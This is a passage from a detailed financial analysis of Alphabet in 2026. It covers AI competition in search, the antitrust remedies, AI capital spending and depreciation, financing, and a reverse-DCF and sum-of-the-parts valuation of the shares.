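Google could even benefit for a while when websites lose free traffic. A shop that used to get visitors from ordinary results may start buying advertisements to replace those visitors, which raises bids. If AI answers also push its advertisements out of sight, the shop may stop advertising on Search.

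Some advertisers are already moving money away from search. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, cites a *New York Times* report about Marshall Evans, a marketer who had cut one client's monthly spending on search advertisements from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services. Landymore also writes that fewer users are clicking on Google's advertisements, but Alphabet's filing shows 8% more paid clicks. One client's budget does not outweigh that total, though it may be an early sign of a change the total does not yet show.

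Advertising buyers told the trade publication Digiday that 10% to 30% of search budgets were facing new scrutiny, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google moves brand AI Overviews aside as buyers question search budgets*. That scrutiny may not lead to cuts. On November 2 Google moved AI Overviews for brand-name searches to the right-hand column, which shows that it can rearrange the page when a design works badly for users or advertisers.

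### Rival assistants

*ChatGPT reaches a fifth of Google search volume as Taboola blames AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT now handles a fifth as many search-like requests as Google. If each request earned as much as a Google search, they would bring in nearly $13 billion a quarter. Google has not lost that much. OpenAI chose the definition of "search-like", many of the requests may have no commercial value, and people would not have made all of them on Google. The number of Google searches is also growing.

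Apple's services chief, Eddy Cue, gave an earlier warning in May 2025, when he testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time the month before and linked the fall to AI. Google replied that total searches from Apple devices were still rising. Both statements can be true, since iPhone owners can also search through Google's own app.

A rival could harm Alphabet most in shopping, because shopping searches attract advertisers. Shopify merchants' orders through AI assistants rose 3.3 times in a year, but they remain a small share of sales.

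Until recently, ChatGPT could draw users away from Google but not advertisers, because it carried no advertisements. A shop whose customers had moved to ChatGPT could not advertise to them there, so it had reason to keep bidding for those who still used Google. That began to change in February 2026, when OpenAI started testing advertisements for US adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The advertisements appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence it. Microsoft also sells advertising in its Copilot assistant, while Anthropic said in February that it would keep its Claude assistant free of advertisements.

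Advertising lets OpenAI cover the cost of serving free users, who might otherwise face stricter limits and return to Google. It also lets advertisers compare what a dollar earns with OpenAI and with Google. Like Google in AI Mode, OpenAI still has to fit advertisements into a conversation without spoiling the answer or losing the user's trust. If neither company manages this, search advertising as a whole could shrink, even if Google keeps its share.

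### What the antitrust remedies change

The remedies in the US search case affect how easily a rival can reach Google's users. Judge Amit Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and allowed Google to keep paying partners such as Apple. The main terms last six years.

| Term of the judgment | Possible effect on search revenue |
|---|---|
| No exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app | Phone makers and browsers can offer a rival assistant alongside Google's products |
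| Default-placement contracts of no more than one year | Rivals can bid for the position every year, which could raise Google's costs or lose it traffic |
| Some search-index and user-interaction data for qualified competitors | Rivals' answers could improve, though Google need not share its advertising data |
| Search results and text advertisements for competitors on commercial terms | New search services could start earning money sooner, with Google receiving part of it |
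| Public disclosure of material changes to advertising auctions | Google would find it harder to raise prices through unannounced changes |

The one-year limit may matter most for search revenue. A long contract would have protected Google's position in Safari while users were deciding which assistant to rely on. Now Apple can reconsider each year, and an AI company with enough money could make an offer. Google can still outbid it, but paying Apple more would reduce Google's profit from the same searches.

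The ban on exclusive deals also covers Gemini, so Google cannot use the kind of contracts for its AI assistant that it used for search. Gemini's success therefore depends more on whether people prefer it, and the app already had a billion users by the third quarter of 2026. The data-sharing terms will probably take longer to matter, since a competitor must first qualify, obtain the data and build a better product with it. An appeal court could loosen or tighten any of these terms.

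## What is AI spending doing to Alphabet's profits and cash?

Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, to $40.6 billion, while its free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion to −$9.1 billion. They moved in opposite directions mainly because Alphabet pays for data centres and chips upfront but deducts their cost from profit over many years.

### How spending reaches the profit figure

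Suppose a company spends $200 billion on servers this year, about what Alphabet plans to spend on all long-lived assets in 2026. Its free cash flow falls by $200 billion immediately. Depreciation lowers its profit by about $33 billion a year if it assumes the servers will last six years, or by $50 billion a year if it assumes four. Total depreciation is the same in both cases, but a longer assumed life moves more of the cost into the future.

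If the company spends the same amount every year, each year's purchases add another layer of depreciation.

| Year | Cash spent | Depreciation, six-year life | Depreciation, four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200bn | $33bn | $50bn |
| 2 | $200bn | $67bn | $100bn |
| 3 | $200bn | $100bn | $150bn |
| 4 | $200bn | $133bn | $200bn |
| 5 | $200bn | $167bn | $200bn |
| 6 | $200bn | $200bn | $200bn |

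Profit therefore keeps falling for years after spending has levelled off, unless the servers bring in enough new revenue to cover the growing charge.

Alphabet is still near the top of this table. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation, Rijo reports. Depreciation rose 49% from a year earlier but equaled only 6.6% of revenue, up from 5.5%.

Some of the spending has not yet affected profit, because depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier.

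### How long the equipment lasts

Since January 2023 Alphabet has assumed that its servers last six years instead of four. That change and a smaller one for network equipment cut depreciation that year by $3.9 billion. Alphabet depreciates its buildings over 7 to 25 years. If it spent 60% of a $200 billion budget on equipment with a six-year life and the rest on buildings with a 20-year life, yearly depreciation on that spending would be about $24 billion, or 15% of its annualized third-quarter operating profit.

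Nobody yet knows whether six years is the right lifespan to assume for the latest AI chips. A chip can keep working but earn less once newer ones do the same job with less electricity, but a company can also move old chips to easier work. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

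At the end of June, Alphabet had about $148 billion of servers and network equipment in use, measured at original cost. Reducing their assumed life from six years to four would increase annual depreciation by as much as $12 billion, or nearly 8% of operating profit. The actual increase would be smaller because Alphabet has already written off some of the older machines. Free cash flow before tax would not change, so it is a useful check on profit when asset lives are in doubt.

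Net profit is even harder to interpret than operating profit, because it includes changes in the value of Alphabet's investments. Net profit for the first half of 2026 was $174.8 billion, including $135.9 billion of pre-tax gains on shares, mostly in SpaceX and an unnamed private company. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its investments. A P/E based on either period's net profit is therefore a poor guide to what Alphabet earns from search or cloud computing.

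### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

Alphabet's capital expenditure was $52.5 billion in 2024, $91.4 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $48.4bn | $24.0bn | $24.5bn |
| Fourth, 2025 | $52.4bn | $27.9bn | $24.5bn |
| First, 2026 | $45.8bn | $35.7bn | $10.1bn |
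| Second, 2026 | $39.0bn | $44.9bn | −$5.9bn |
| Third, 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |

Capital expenditure explains only part of the third-quarter deficit. Alphabet also tied up $17.4 billion in items such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and inventory. Without that, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Some of this money should come back when customers pay. But inventory also rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet needs more inventory because it now sells systems built around its TPUs, the AI chips it designs.

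Delayed payments, however, temporarily raise free cash flow. At the end of June, Alphabet had received $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Paying for it will reduce free cash flow.

The figure of about $200 billion for 2026 is company guidance. Rijo calculates that Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, which implies $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. According to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026), management raised its forecast in July. If cash from operations stays at the third quarter's level, fourth-quarter free cash flow will be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion.

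The figure for 2027 is less certain. Gerut writes that capital expenditure should rise to $300 billion but doesn't say whose forecast this is. Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said more detail would come in the fourth quarter. Until then, the $300 billion is best treated as an outside estimate.

### Selling shares and bonds

In June 2026 Alphabet announced one of the largest share sales ever. Alphabet (2026) first proposed raising $80 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, an investment and insurance group. Gerut puts the total at $84.8 billion, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) puts it at $90 billion.

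These totals include a $40 billion programme that allows Alphabet to sell shares gradually at the market price. By the end of June, it had sold none of those shares. It had received $49.6 billion from other share sales, with $30.5 billion from ordinary shares and $19.1 billion from preferred shares. The preferred shares pay a 6.25% yearly dividend and turn into ordinary shares in 2029. Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, bringing the total raised to about $62 billion.

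Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* argues that only $50 billion of the original $80 billion matters to investors, because $30 billion would cover taxes on shares given to employees. Alphabet has usually kept back some of those shares and paid the tax in cash, which cost it $10.8 billion in the first half of the year. If it sells new shares to raise the money instead, it saves that cash. Morningstar calls this an administrative change, but the additional shares reduce existing owners' stake.

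This reduction is called dilution. The invented company from earlier has one million shares at $100 and a yearly profit of $4 million. If it sells 100,000 new shares for $10 million, an investor who owned 10% now owns 9.1%, and profit per share drops from $4 to $3.64 until the new money earns something. A 4% return on that money would restore profit per share to $4, but would be too low for owners who require 9%.

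Dilution does not make existing owners poorer if the company sells the new shares at a fair price and earns the return they require on the money. If the price is too low, they lose value. For example, if the invented company's shares were really worth $125, selling the new ones at $100 would lower the value of each share to $122.73.

Alphabet's dilution has been small so far. The ordinary shares it sold in June added 0.7% to the number outstanding, and the preferred shares will add about 0.4% when they convert. Alphabet has also stopped buying back shares; it spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. The number of shares fell 1% in 2025, then rose 1.2% in the first half of 2026.

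Issuing bonds doesn't dilute shareholders, but Alphabet has to pay interest on them whether or not its data centres make money. Its long-term debt doubled to $98.2 billion in the first half of the year, and it issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. One sterling bond falls due in 2126 and pays 6.125%. Interest cost $1.3 billion in the second quarter, five times as much as a year earlier but only 3% of operating profit.

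Alphabet raised $105.8 billion from shares and debt even though its free cash flow for the first half was still slightly positive, at $4.3 billion. It spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. It added about $35 billion to its reserves. By the end of June it held $242.5 billion in cash and securities, although $80 billion of that was SpaceX stock it could not yet freely sell.

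### What Alphabet has promised to pay

Alphabet has also signed contracts for far more than it has borrowed. Rijo gives the totals from its third-quarter filing.

| Commitment at September 30, 2026 | Amount | When Alphabet pays | Is it a debt now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $924.4bn | As suppliers deliver | No |
| Leases that have not started | $130.5bn | Over the life of each lease | No, but each lease becomes a liability when it starts |
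| Backstops and guarantees | $98.5bn | Only if another company fails to pay | No, though the accounts record a small liability for the risk |

Most of the purchases are long-term orders for chips and other equipment. Alphabet does not owe the money until the supplier delivers. Much of the total is future capital expenditure, so adding it to spending forecasts would count it twice.

These contracts make spending harder to cut. Their total grew by $113 billion in three months, from $811 billion in June to $924.4 billion. Alphabet expects to complete most of its long-term supply agreements by 2030. If the whole amount fell due evenly by then, Alphabet would pay about $217 billion a year, more than this year's capital expenditure. The actual pattern will differ because some of the chips are for resale and some energy contracts run until 2054.

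When Google backstops a data-centre lease, it promises to pay the rent if the tenant can't, so lenders will finance the building on the strength of Google's credit. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that signed backstops grew from $16.9 billion in December to $48 billion in September.

The maximum greatly overstates the likely cost, because after a default Alphabet could use the building itself or rent it to someone else. At the end of June, Alphabet valued its obligation under $43.8 billion of these backstops at $0.8 billion, or about 2% of the maximum, up from 0.4% in December. But if demand for AI computing fell, many tenants could default together, at a time when Alphabet would have little use for the space and few other tenants to choose from.

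### Why the boom raises total profits

Damodaran describes a boost to total US profits that arises because suppliers report sales at once while builders spread the cost over time. This boost fades if construction stays level instead of growing. The table assumes that the builders in the earlier example buy the same $100 billion of chips every year instead of once. It again leaves out tax and any revenue from customers.

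| Year | Suppliers' profit | Builders' depreciation | Effect on combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60bn | $20bn | +$40bn |
| 2 | $60bn | $40bn | +$20bn |
| 3 | $60bn | $60bn | 0 |
| 4 | $60bn | $80bn | −$20bn |
| 5 | $60bn | $100bn | −$40bn |

Combined cash falls by $40 billion in each of these years. The boost to combined profit disappears by the third year, even though suppliers are selling as much as before. It would disappear sooner if builders stopped buying after the first year, because suppliers would lose their $60 billion while builders kept recording depreciation. Combined profit can stay up only if purchases keep growing or customers bring in enough revenue.

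This matters for anyone who judges the whole market by its profits. At the start of October, Damodaran estimated that share prices implied a yearly return of 8.99%, a premium of 3.70 percentage points over ten-year government bonds. That estimate depends on forecasts of earnings and cash flows, so the true premium is lower if analysts have assumed that a temporary boost will last.

### Do customers' contracts justify the spending?

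The first argument for the spending is the backlog, which reached $567.7 billion in September. Alphabet says it is building to meet customer demand. Google Cloud's third-quarter operating profit, after deducting its share of depreciation, rose $7.5 billion from a year earlier, an increase of $30 billion at a yearly rate. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, argues that Alphabet's difficulty is paying for the construction, not finding customers.

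Cloud's rising profit is good evidence that earlier investments are paying off. It is weaker evidence about the newest ones, many of which have not started depreciating. Part of the growth also came from selling TPU systems, which does not require Alphabet to own more data centres.

The backlog is also less reassuring than its size suggests. In June Alphabet expected to recognise just over half of it as revenue within two years, or roughly $130 billion a year. That is only a little more than Cloud's current yearly rate of $123 billion, so existing contracts may use today's capacity without filling much of what Alphabet is adding. New customers, heavier use by existing ones, or Google's own products would have to fill the rest. The backlog's value also depends on whether customers can pay, which a later section examines.

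Comparing the $567.7 billion backlog with $924.4 billion of purchases makes the spending look worse than it is, because some of the purchases are equipment for Search, YouTube and Gemini. Those products have almost no contracted revenue, so the backlog can't be used to judge whether that part of the spending will pay off.

A better test is how much cash the new assets must produce. To recover $200 billion over six years and earn 9%, they would need to bring in about $45 billion a year after running costs. If they lasted only four years, they would need to bring in about $62 billion a year. Buildings last longer than servers, which lowers the requirement, while tax raises it. Each further year of $200 billion in spending would add a similar annual requirement.

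## How much future growth is in Alphabet's share price?

Expected future growth accounts for about half of Alphabet's share price. To justify its price at the end of October 2026, Alphabet would have to increase its revenue by about 10% a year for ten years, keep its profit margin from falling, and invest a much smaller share of its revenue by the tenth year.

These calculations use the closing price on October 29, 2026, the first trading day after the third-quarter results, so the price reflects those results. The shares had closed at $324.89 the day before, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Alphabet had 12.23 billion shares in July, so its market capitalisation before the fall was about $3.97 trillion. It lost $482 billion on October 29, which left about $3.49 trillion, or $285 a share.

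The share price has since moved. *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) reports a rise of about 7% on November 30 alone. As a rough guide, each 10% rise in the share price adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly growth that Alphabet needs.

### Why the headline P/E misleads

On September 23, Google Finance showed a P/E of 16.83 for Alphabet, based on earnings of $19.90 a share over the previous year. Of that, $14.24 came from the first half of 2026, when gains on shareholdings made up most of Alphabet's pre-tax profit. Those gains help explain why the shares look cheap for a company whose revenue is growing 25% a year.

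In the third quarter, an investment loss distorted profit the other way. It reduced net profit by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) puts the effect at 55 cents a share. Adding the loss back gives earnings of $2.67 a share, still well below the roughly $3.01 analysts had expected.

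The P/E at $285 a share therefore depends almost entirely on which profit goes into it.

| Profit used | Per share | P/E |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $36.44 | 8 |
| Past four quarters | $19.15 | 15 |
| Third quarter, times four | $8.48 | 34 |
| Third quarter without the investment loss, times four | $10.68 | 27 |
| Third-quarter operating profit after tax, times four | $10.75 | 27 |

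The last row is the most useful because it uses operating profit, which leaves out gains and losses on shareholdings. Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $162 billion a year. In the first half of 2026 its tax charge was 19% of pre-tax profit, and applying that rate gives an after-tax profit of $131 billion. Using the first nine months instead of the third quarter gives almost the same result.

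Calculating this normalised profit still takes some judgement. Rijo notes that Alphabet's accounts include a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act. An analyst could add the charge back as a one-off, but regulators fine Google often enough that it is reasonable to treat fines as a running cost.

### What current profit is worth

An investor who leaves investment gains out of profit must also leave the investments out of the price. At the end of June, Alphabet held $242 billion in cash and securities and $131 billion in stakes that it could not readily sell. Subtracting long-term debt and preferred shares leaves $257 billion, rounded down here to $250 billion to allow for the third quarter's losses. Investors were therefore paying about $3.24 trillion for Alphabet's operating businesses, or 25 times their normalised profit.

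If that profit stayed at $131 billion for ever, it would be worth $1.46 trillion at a 9% discount rate.

| Part of the price | Total | Per share | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current profit, held constant for ever | $1.46tn | $119 | 42% |
| Cash and investments, minus debt and preferred shares | $0.25tn | $20 | 7% |
| Growth | $1.78tn | $146 | 51% |
| **Market capitalisation** | **$3.49tn** | **$285** | **100%** |

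By this measure Alphabet is not unusual, since growth made up a similar share of the S&P 500's price at the start of 2026.

The no-growth value is probably a little too high, because Alphabet has already bought equipment that it has not started to depreciate. If the $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service in June added no revenue, depreciating them would lower after-tax profit by about $12 billion a year. Growth would then have to account for 55% of the price.

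### The growth that the price requires

A reverse discounted cash flow analysis starts from the market price and calculates the growth needed to justify it. This one takes $3.24 trillion as the value of Alphabet's businesses and solves for the constant rate of revenue growth over ten years that would produce that value.

| Input | Assumption | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue | $510bn a year | Third quarter of 2026, times four |
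| Operating margin | 32% in every year | 31.8% in the third quarter, 36% in the first |
| Tax | 19% of operating profit | 19% in the first half of 2026 |
| Capital expenditure | 45% of revenue for two years, then falling by five points a year to 20% in year 7 | 40% in the third quarter, 15% in 2024 |
| Depreciation | 15% of the book value of property and equipment at the start of the year | Roughly a mix of six-year servers and 20-year buildings |
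| Starting book value | $364bn | June's figure plus third-quarter spending, minus depreciation |
| Growth after year 10 | 4% a year | |
| Discount rate | 9% | |

Each year's free cash flow is operating profit after tax, plus depreciation, minus capital expenditure. The model counts employees' pay in shares as a cost and leaves out delays in customers' payments. After year 10, property and equipment grow at the same 4% as revenue.

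Revenue growth of 10% a year gives a value of $283 a share, within 1% of the market price. Some of the years look like this:

| Year | Revenue | Operating profit after tax | Depreciation | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $561bn | $145bn | $55bn | $252bn | −$52bn |
| 2 | $617bn | $160bn | $84bn | $278bn | −$33bn |
| 3 | $679bn | $176bn | $113bn | $272bn | $18bn |
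| 5 | $821bn | $213bn | $156bn | $246bn | $122bn |
| 7 | $994bn | $258bn | $178bn | $199bn | $237bn |
| 10 | $1,323bn | $343bn | $195bn | $265bn | $273bn |

The first five years account for only 2% of the value, because deficits in the early years offset most of the cash generated later in that period. The years after year 10 account for about four-fifths. An investor who buys Alphabet at this price is mostly paying for cash the company is expected to generate in the 2030s and 2040s.

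By year 10, Alphabet would have to earn $813 billion a year more than it does now. That is over three times Damodaran's estimate of what all AI products and services earn today. If Google Services grew 6% a year, Google Cloud would have to grow about 18% a year for the whole decade to supply the rest.

The assumption of a 32% operating margin is more demanding than it looks, because depreciation rises from under 7% of revenue today to 19% in year 5. To keep that margin, Alphabet would have to cut its other costs from 62% of revenue to 49%. It could do some of that by using AI in its own work, or by spreading salaries and research costs over more revenue. But the margin recently fell from 34.0% in the second quarter to 31.8% in the third, according to Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026).

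The next table gives the yearly revenue growth that justifies the price at other margins and discount rates. Each margin applies from the first year.

| Operating margin | 8% discount rate | 9% discount rate | 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 28% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 32% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 36% | 5% | 8% | 11% |

Four percentage points of margin matter about as much as two or three percentage points of growth. An investor who expects fast growth from AI but weaker margins may therefore be no more optimistic about the shares than one who expects slow growth and steady margins.

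The required growth also depends on when capital expenditure falls. If it settles at 30% of revenue from year 5 instead of continuing down to 20%, and the extra equipment brings in no extra revenue, the required growth rises from 10% to about 13%. Alphabet would have to pay for the equipment in cash, and the additional depreciation would reduce its margin. Management has not yet indicated when spending will fall, and Huamani reports that Ashkenazi still expects it to "increase significantly" in 2027.

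Long-term growth is the least certain input and has one of the largest effects on the result. If Alphabet grew 3% a year after year 10 instead of 4%, it would need to grow about 11.5% a year in the first ten years to justify its share price.

### How interest rates change the answer

The 9% discount rate is close to Damodaran's end-of-September estimate of the return on the whole US market. That estimate had risen since the start of the year.

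| | Start of 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year US government bond yield | 4.18% | 5.29% |
| Implied equity risk premium | 4.23% | 3.70% |
| Expected return on shares | 8.41% | 8.99% |

Bond yields rose by 1.11 percentage points, but the expected return on shares rose by only about half as much, because investors accepted a smaller premium for holding shares. Damodaran notes that the premium fell below 4% in September for the first time in 2026.

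The smaller premium makes Alphabet's price easier to justify. At a discount rate of 8.99%, the October price requires revenue growth of 10% a year. If investors had still demanded a premium of 4.23 points on top of the higher yield, the discount rate would have been 9.52% and the required growth between 11% and 12%. At the start-of-year rate of 8.41%, the same price would have required growth of about 8%.

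Damodaran derives this premium from share prices, so a 9% discount rate based on it takes the level of the whole market as given. Investors can use that rate to judge whether Alphabet's price is reasonable compared with other shares. But if the whole market is too expensive, Alphabet's shares can look reasonably priced by this comparison and still give buyers a poor return.

Alphabet may also need a higher discount rate than the average company. Google Finance gives it a beta of 1.21, meaning its shares have tended to move 21% more than the market. Analysts normally allow for this by multiplying the premium by beta, which gives a discount rate of about 9.8% and a required growth rate of about 12%. Beta depends on the period and index used to measure it, so 12% is no more accurate than 10%, but most plausible corrections to the discount rate raise the required growth rate.

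### How often companies grow this fast

Alphabet has grown faster than this before. Its revenue rose about 18% a year between 2015 and 2025, but it started from $75 billion and now has to grow from about $510 billion.

The usual check on such a forecast is a base rate, the share of similar companies that achieved the same growth in the past. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) studied US companies over nearly five decades and found that only about a tenth grew by more than 18% a year for ten years. High profit growth in the past predicted high growth later no better than chance, and analysts' long-term forecasts were too optimistic.

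By that standard, 10% a year is demanding but far from extraordinary, though it is harder for a large company. In *The Base Rate Book* (2016), Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd found that larger companies grow more slowly on average and that their growth rates vary less, so very fast growth is rarer among them.

Few companies have ever started a decade with revenue near $500 billion. Walmart's revenue grew 3.4% a year, from $486 billion in the year to January 2015 to $681 billion ten years later. Amazon's grew 11% a year, from $470 billion in 2021 to $717 billion in 2025. Two companies are too few to establish a base rate, but Amazon's growth shows that a business of this size can grow at roughly the rate Alphabet needs, at least for a while. Much of Amazon's revenue came from low-margin retailing, where growth is worth less to shareholders.

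AI is one reason the historical record may not apply to Alphabet. The company's growth has sped up as it has become larger, from 15% in 2025 to 25% in the third quarter of 2026, and customers have signed contracts worth $567.7 billion in future revenue. If revenue grew 20% in each of the next two years, Alphabet would need to grow only about 8% a year over the following eight to reach the same size. Older studies also include few companies that sell digital products worldwide.

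But this evidence is mostly about the next few years, which account for very little of Alphabet's value. Contracts signed in 2026 are little help in predicting its growth in 2034, when the base rates for large companies may again be the best guide. AI could also raise revenue across the whole industry while competition between Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others holds down each company's profits. The base rates also measure growth but not the investment it required. A company that matches the fast growers of the past by investing 40% of its revenue creates less value than they did.

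A sensible forecast would therefore rely mostly on current growth for the first two or three years, then increasingly on the historical record. On this approach, 10% a year is possible, but closer to a good outcome than an average one.

### Published valuations

Morningstar, an investment research firm, was more optimistic in late July, when it valued Alphabet at $433 a share. In *How Alphabet Is Building an End-to-End AI Business* (2026), Dave Sekera, the firm's chief US market strategist, said the shares were trading at about $320, 26% below that value. He pointed to the growing cloud backlog, the 17% rise in search revenue and Alphabet's presence at every stage of AI, from chips to finished products. He also expected free cash flow to be negative in both 2026 and 2027.

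*$GOOG valuation model (2026)*, from an investment newsletter by compoundinglab (2026), values Alphabet at $335 a share. The model assumes that revenue grows by an average of 17% a year for five years, 9.5% for the next five and 2.6% forever after, and it uses a discount rate of 9.6%. It also makes the severe assumption that Alphabet has to invest $2 for every extra dollar of yearly revenue at first, falling to $1 by year 10.

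Putting these values through the reverse calculation, with a 32% margin and a 9% discount rate, shows how much growth each one needs.

| Share price or estimate | Required revenue growth for ten years |
|---|---|
| $268, lowest price in the year to October 28 | 9% |
| $285, price on October 29 | 10% |
| $325, price on October 28 | 12% |
| $335, compoundinglab's estimate | 12% |
| $409, highest price in the year to October 28 | 15% |
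| $433, Morningstar's estimate | 15% |

Morningstar's estimate is $98 higher than compoundinglab's, but Morningstar doesn't necessarily expect more from AI. Different assumptions about the discount rate and growth after year 10, which have little to do with AI, are enough to produce the whole gap. Suppose both used the same ten-year forecast, with 15% growth and the same investment. At a 9% discount rate and 4% growth after year 10, the forecast is worth about $433 a share. At compoundinglab's 9.6% and 2.6%, it is worth about $325.

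Sekera did not give the growth or discount rates behind the $433, so this does not prove where the two disagree. Morningstar could equally expect faster growth, higher margins or a better return on the new data centres. For example, with 10% growth and a 9% discount rate, a value of $433 would require an operating margin of about 45%, which looks unlikely when depreciation is rising so quickly.

The newsletter also shows how quickly an estimate can change. Its author valued Alphabet at $259 a share in 2025, sold at $314 that November, and then raised the estimate by 29% in 2026. Estimates of fair value often rise after prices do, sometimes because the business has improved and sometimes because the higher price makes optimistic forecasts seem more reasonable.

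Damodaran distinguishes pricing a share, which depends on how many people want to buy or sell it, from valuing the business from its cash. In *Wall Street’s ‘dean of valuation’ grades 9 trillion-dollar stocks*, Erlichman (2026) reports that Damodaran thinks Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies worth over a trillion dollars that owe that status to AI. Alphabet had passed a trillion dollars before the AI boom. But it has since added about $2.5 trillion, and its earlier size does not show how much of that increase came from AI.

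## Can AI's contribution be separated from the core business?

Investors can value Alphabet's businesses one by one, but AI is not one of those businesses. Search, Cloud, subscriptions and Waymo all use it, often on the same chips. Any estimate of AI's contribution therefore depends on an assumption about what Alphabet would look like without it.

### Valuing Alphabet in parts

In a sum-of-the-parts valuation, analysts value each of a company's businesses separately and add the results. This method suits companies whose businesses grow at different speeds. A buyer would pay more for a dollar of profit from Cloud, which doubled its revenue in a year, than for a dollar from advertising, which grew 11%.

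The table values each main business at its annualized third-quarter operating profit, after tax, times an assumed multiple. Alphabet reports one combined profit for advertising and subscriptions, so the table uses the same margin for both.

| Part | Yearly profit after tax | Multiple | Value | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $108bn | 20 | $2,160bn | $177 |
| Subscriptions, platforms and devices | $19bn | 20 | $380bn | $31 |
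| Google Cloud | $36bn | 30 | $1,080bn | $88 |
| Central costs | −$25bn | 20 | −$500bn | −$41 |
| Waymo | – | – | $100bn | $8 |
| SpaceX shares | – | – | $85bn | $7 |
| Private stakes, mainly Anthropic | – | – | $130bn | $11 |
| Other cash and securities, minus debt and preferred shares | – | – | $35bn | $3 |
| **Total** | | | **$3,470bn** | **$284** |

These multiples were chosen to bring the total close to the October 29 share price of $285, so the match is not evidence that they are right.

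Waymo has no profit, so it can't be valued at a multiple of earnings. Hong notes that Other Bets, the segment that includes Waymo, lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The table lists Alphabet's stake in Waymo at $100 billion, less than the company's $126 billion valuation in February, because outside investors own part of it. The table counts the rest of Other Bets as zero, which makes little difference to the total. Alphabet has agreed to sell one of these businesses, the internet provider GFiber, for $3.5 billion in cash and notes plus a 49.99% stake in the new owner.

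Alphabet's SpaceX stake was worth $94.1 billion at the end of June. By the end of September Alphabet held 555 million SpaceX shares, the largest holding in a portfolio worth $88.3 billion, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026). One private company makes up most of Alphabet's other stakes. Alphabet's filing does not name it, but it is almost certainly Anthropic, since 凤凰网 attributes the second quarter's investment gains to SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet revalues a private stake like this only when someone trades similar shares or the stake loses value, so its reported value mostly reflects what a few investors paid in the latest funding round. Alphabet would also owe tax if it sold either stake, and its deferred tax liabilities rose from $0.9 billion to $22.8 billion in the first half of the year as these gains built up.

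Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change | Total per share | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising multiple of 15 | $240 | −16% |
| Advertising multiple of 25 | $328 | +16% |
| Cloud multiple of 20 | $254 | −10% |
| Cloud multiple of 40 | $313 | +10% |
| Waymo worth nothing | $276 | −3% |
| Central costs left out | $325 | +14% |

Cutting the advertising multiple from 20 to 15 lowers the valuation by $540 billion, more than the combined value of Waymo, the SpaceX shares and the private stakes. Central costs are easy to leave out by mistake because they don't belong to any of the businesses an analyst values separately.

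AI's share of Alphabet's value is also unclear from the table. If Cloud, Waymo, SpaceX and the private stakes were all counted as AI, that share would be 40%, or 26% after charging all the central costs to AI. Both figures leave out AI's contribution to search and include a good deal that isn't AI, such as office software and rockets.

### Where Alphabet reports the cost of AI

The segment note in Alphabet's second-quarter filing, its Form 10-Q, shows that AI costs end up in several places.

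| Cost | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Engineers and inventory that serve one segment | In that segment |
| Shared data centres and chips, including depreciation | Divided among segments, generally by usage, headcount or revenue |
| Shared research on general AI models, including the computing power it uses | In central costs, outside every segment |

Central costs were $5.8 billion in the second quarter, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier, and rose to $7.65 billion in the third. They also include some legal costs, fines and philanthropy, and Alphabet does not disclose how much it spends on AI models. If $5 billion of the third-quarter figure were model research and half of that were for Cloud's benefit, charging that half to Cloud would lower its operating margin from 36% to 28%.

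US accounting rules allow this arrangement. A company must report its segments the way its chief decision maker, in this case Pichai, reviews them. It must give each segment's revenue, profit and main expenses, and reconcile the totals with the company's accounts. It does not have to divide central costs among the segments, or report a segment's assets if the decision maker doesn't use that information. Alphabet says it does not use asset information to evaluate its segments, so investors cannot calculate what Cloud earns on the money invested in it.

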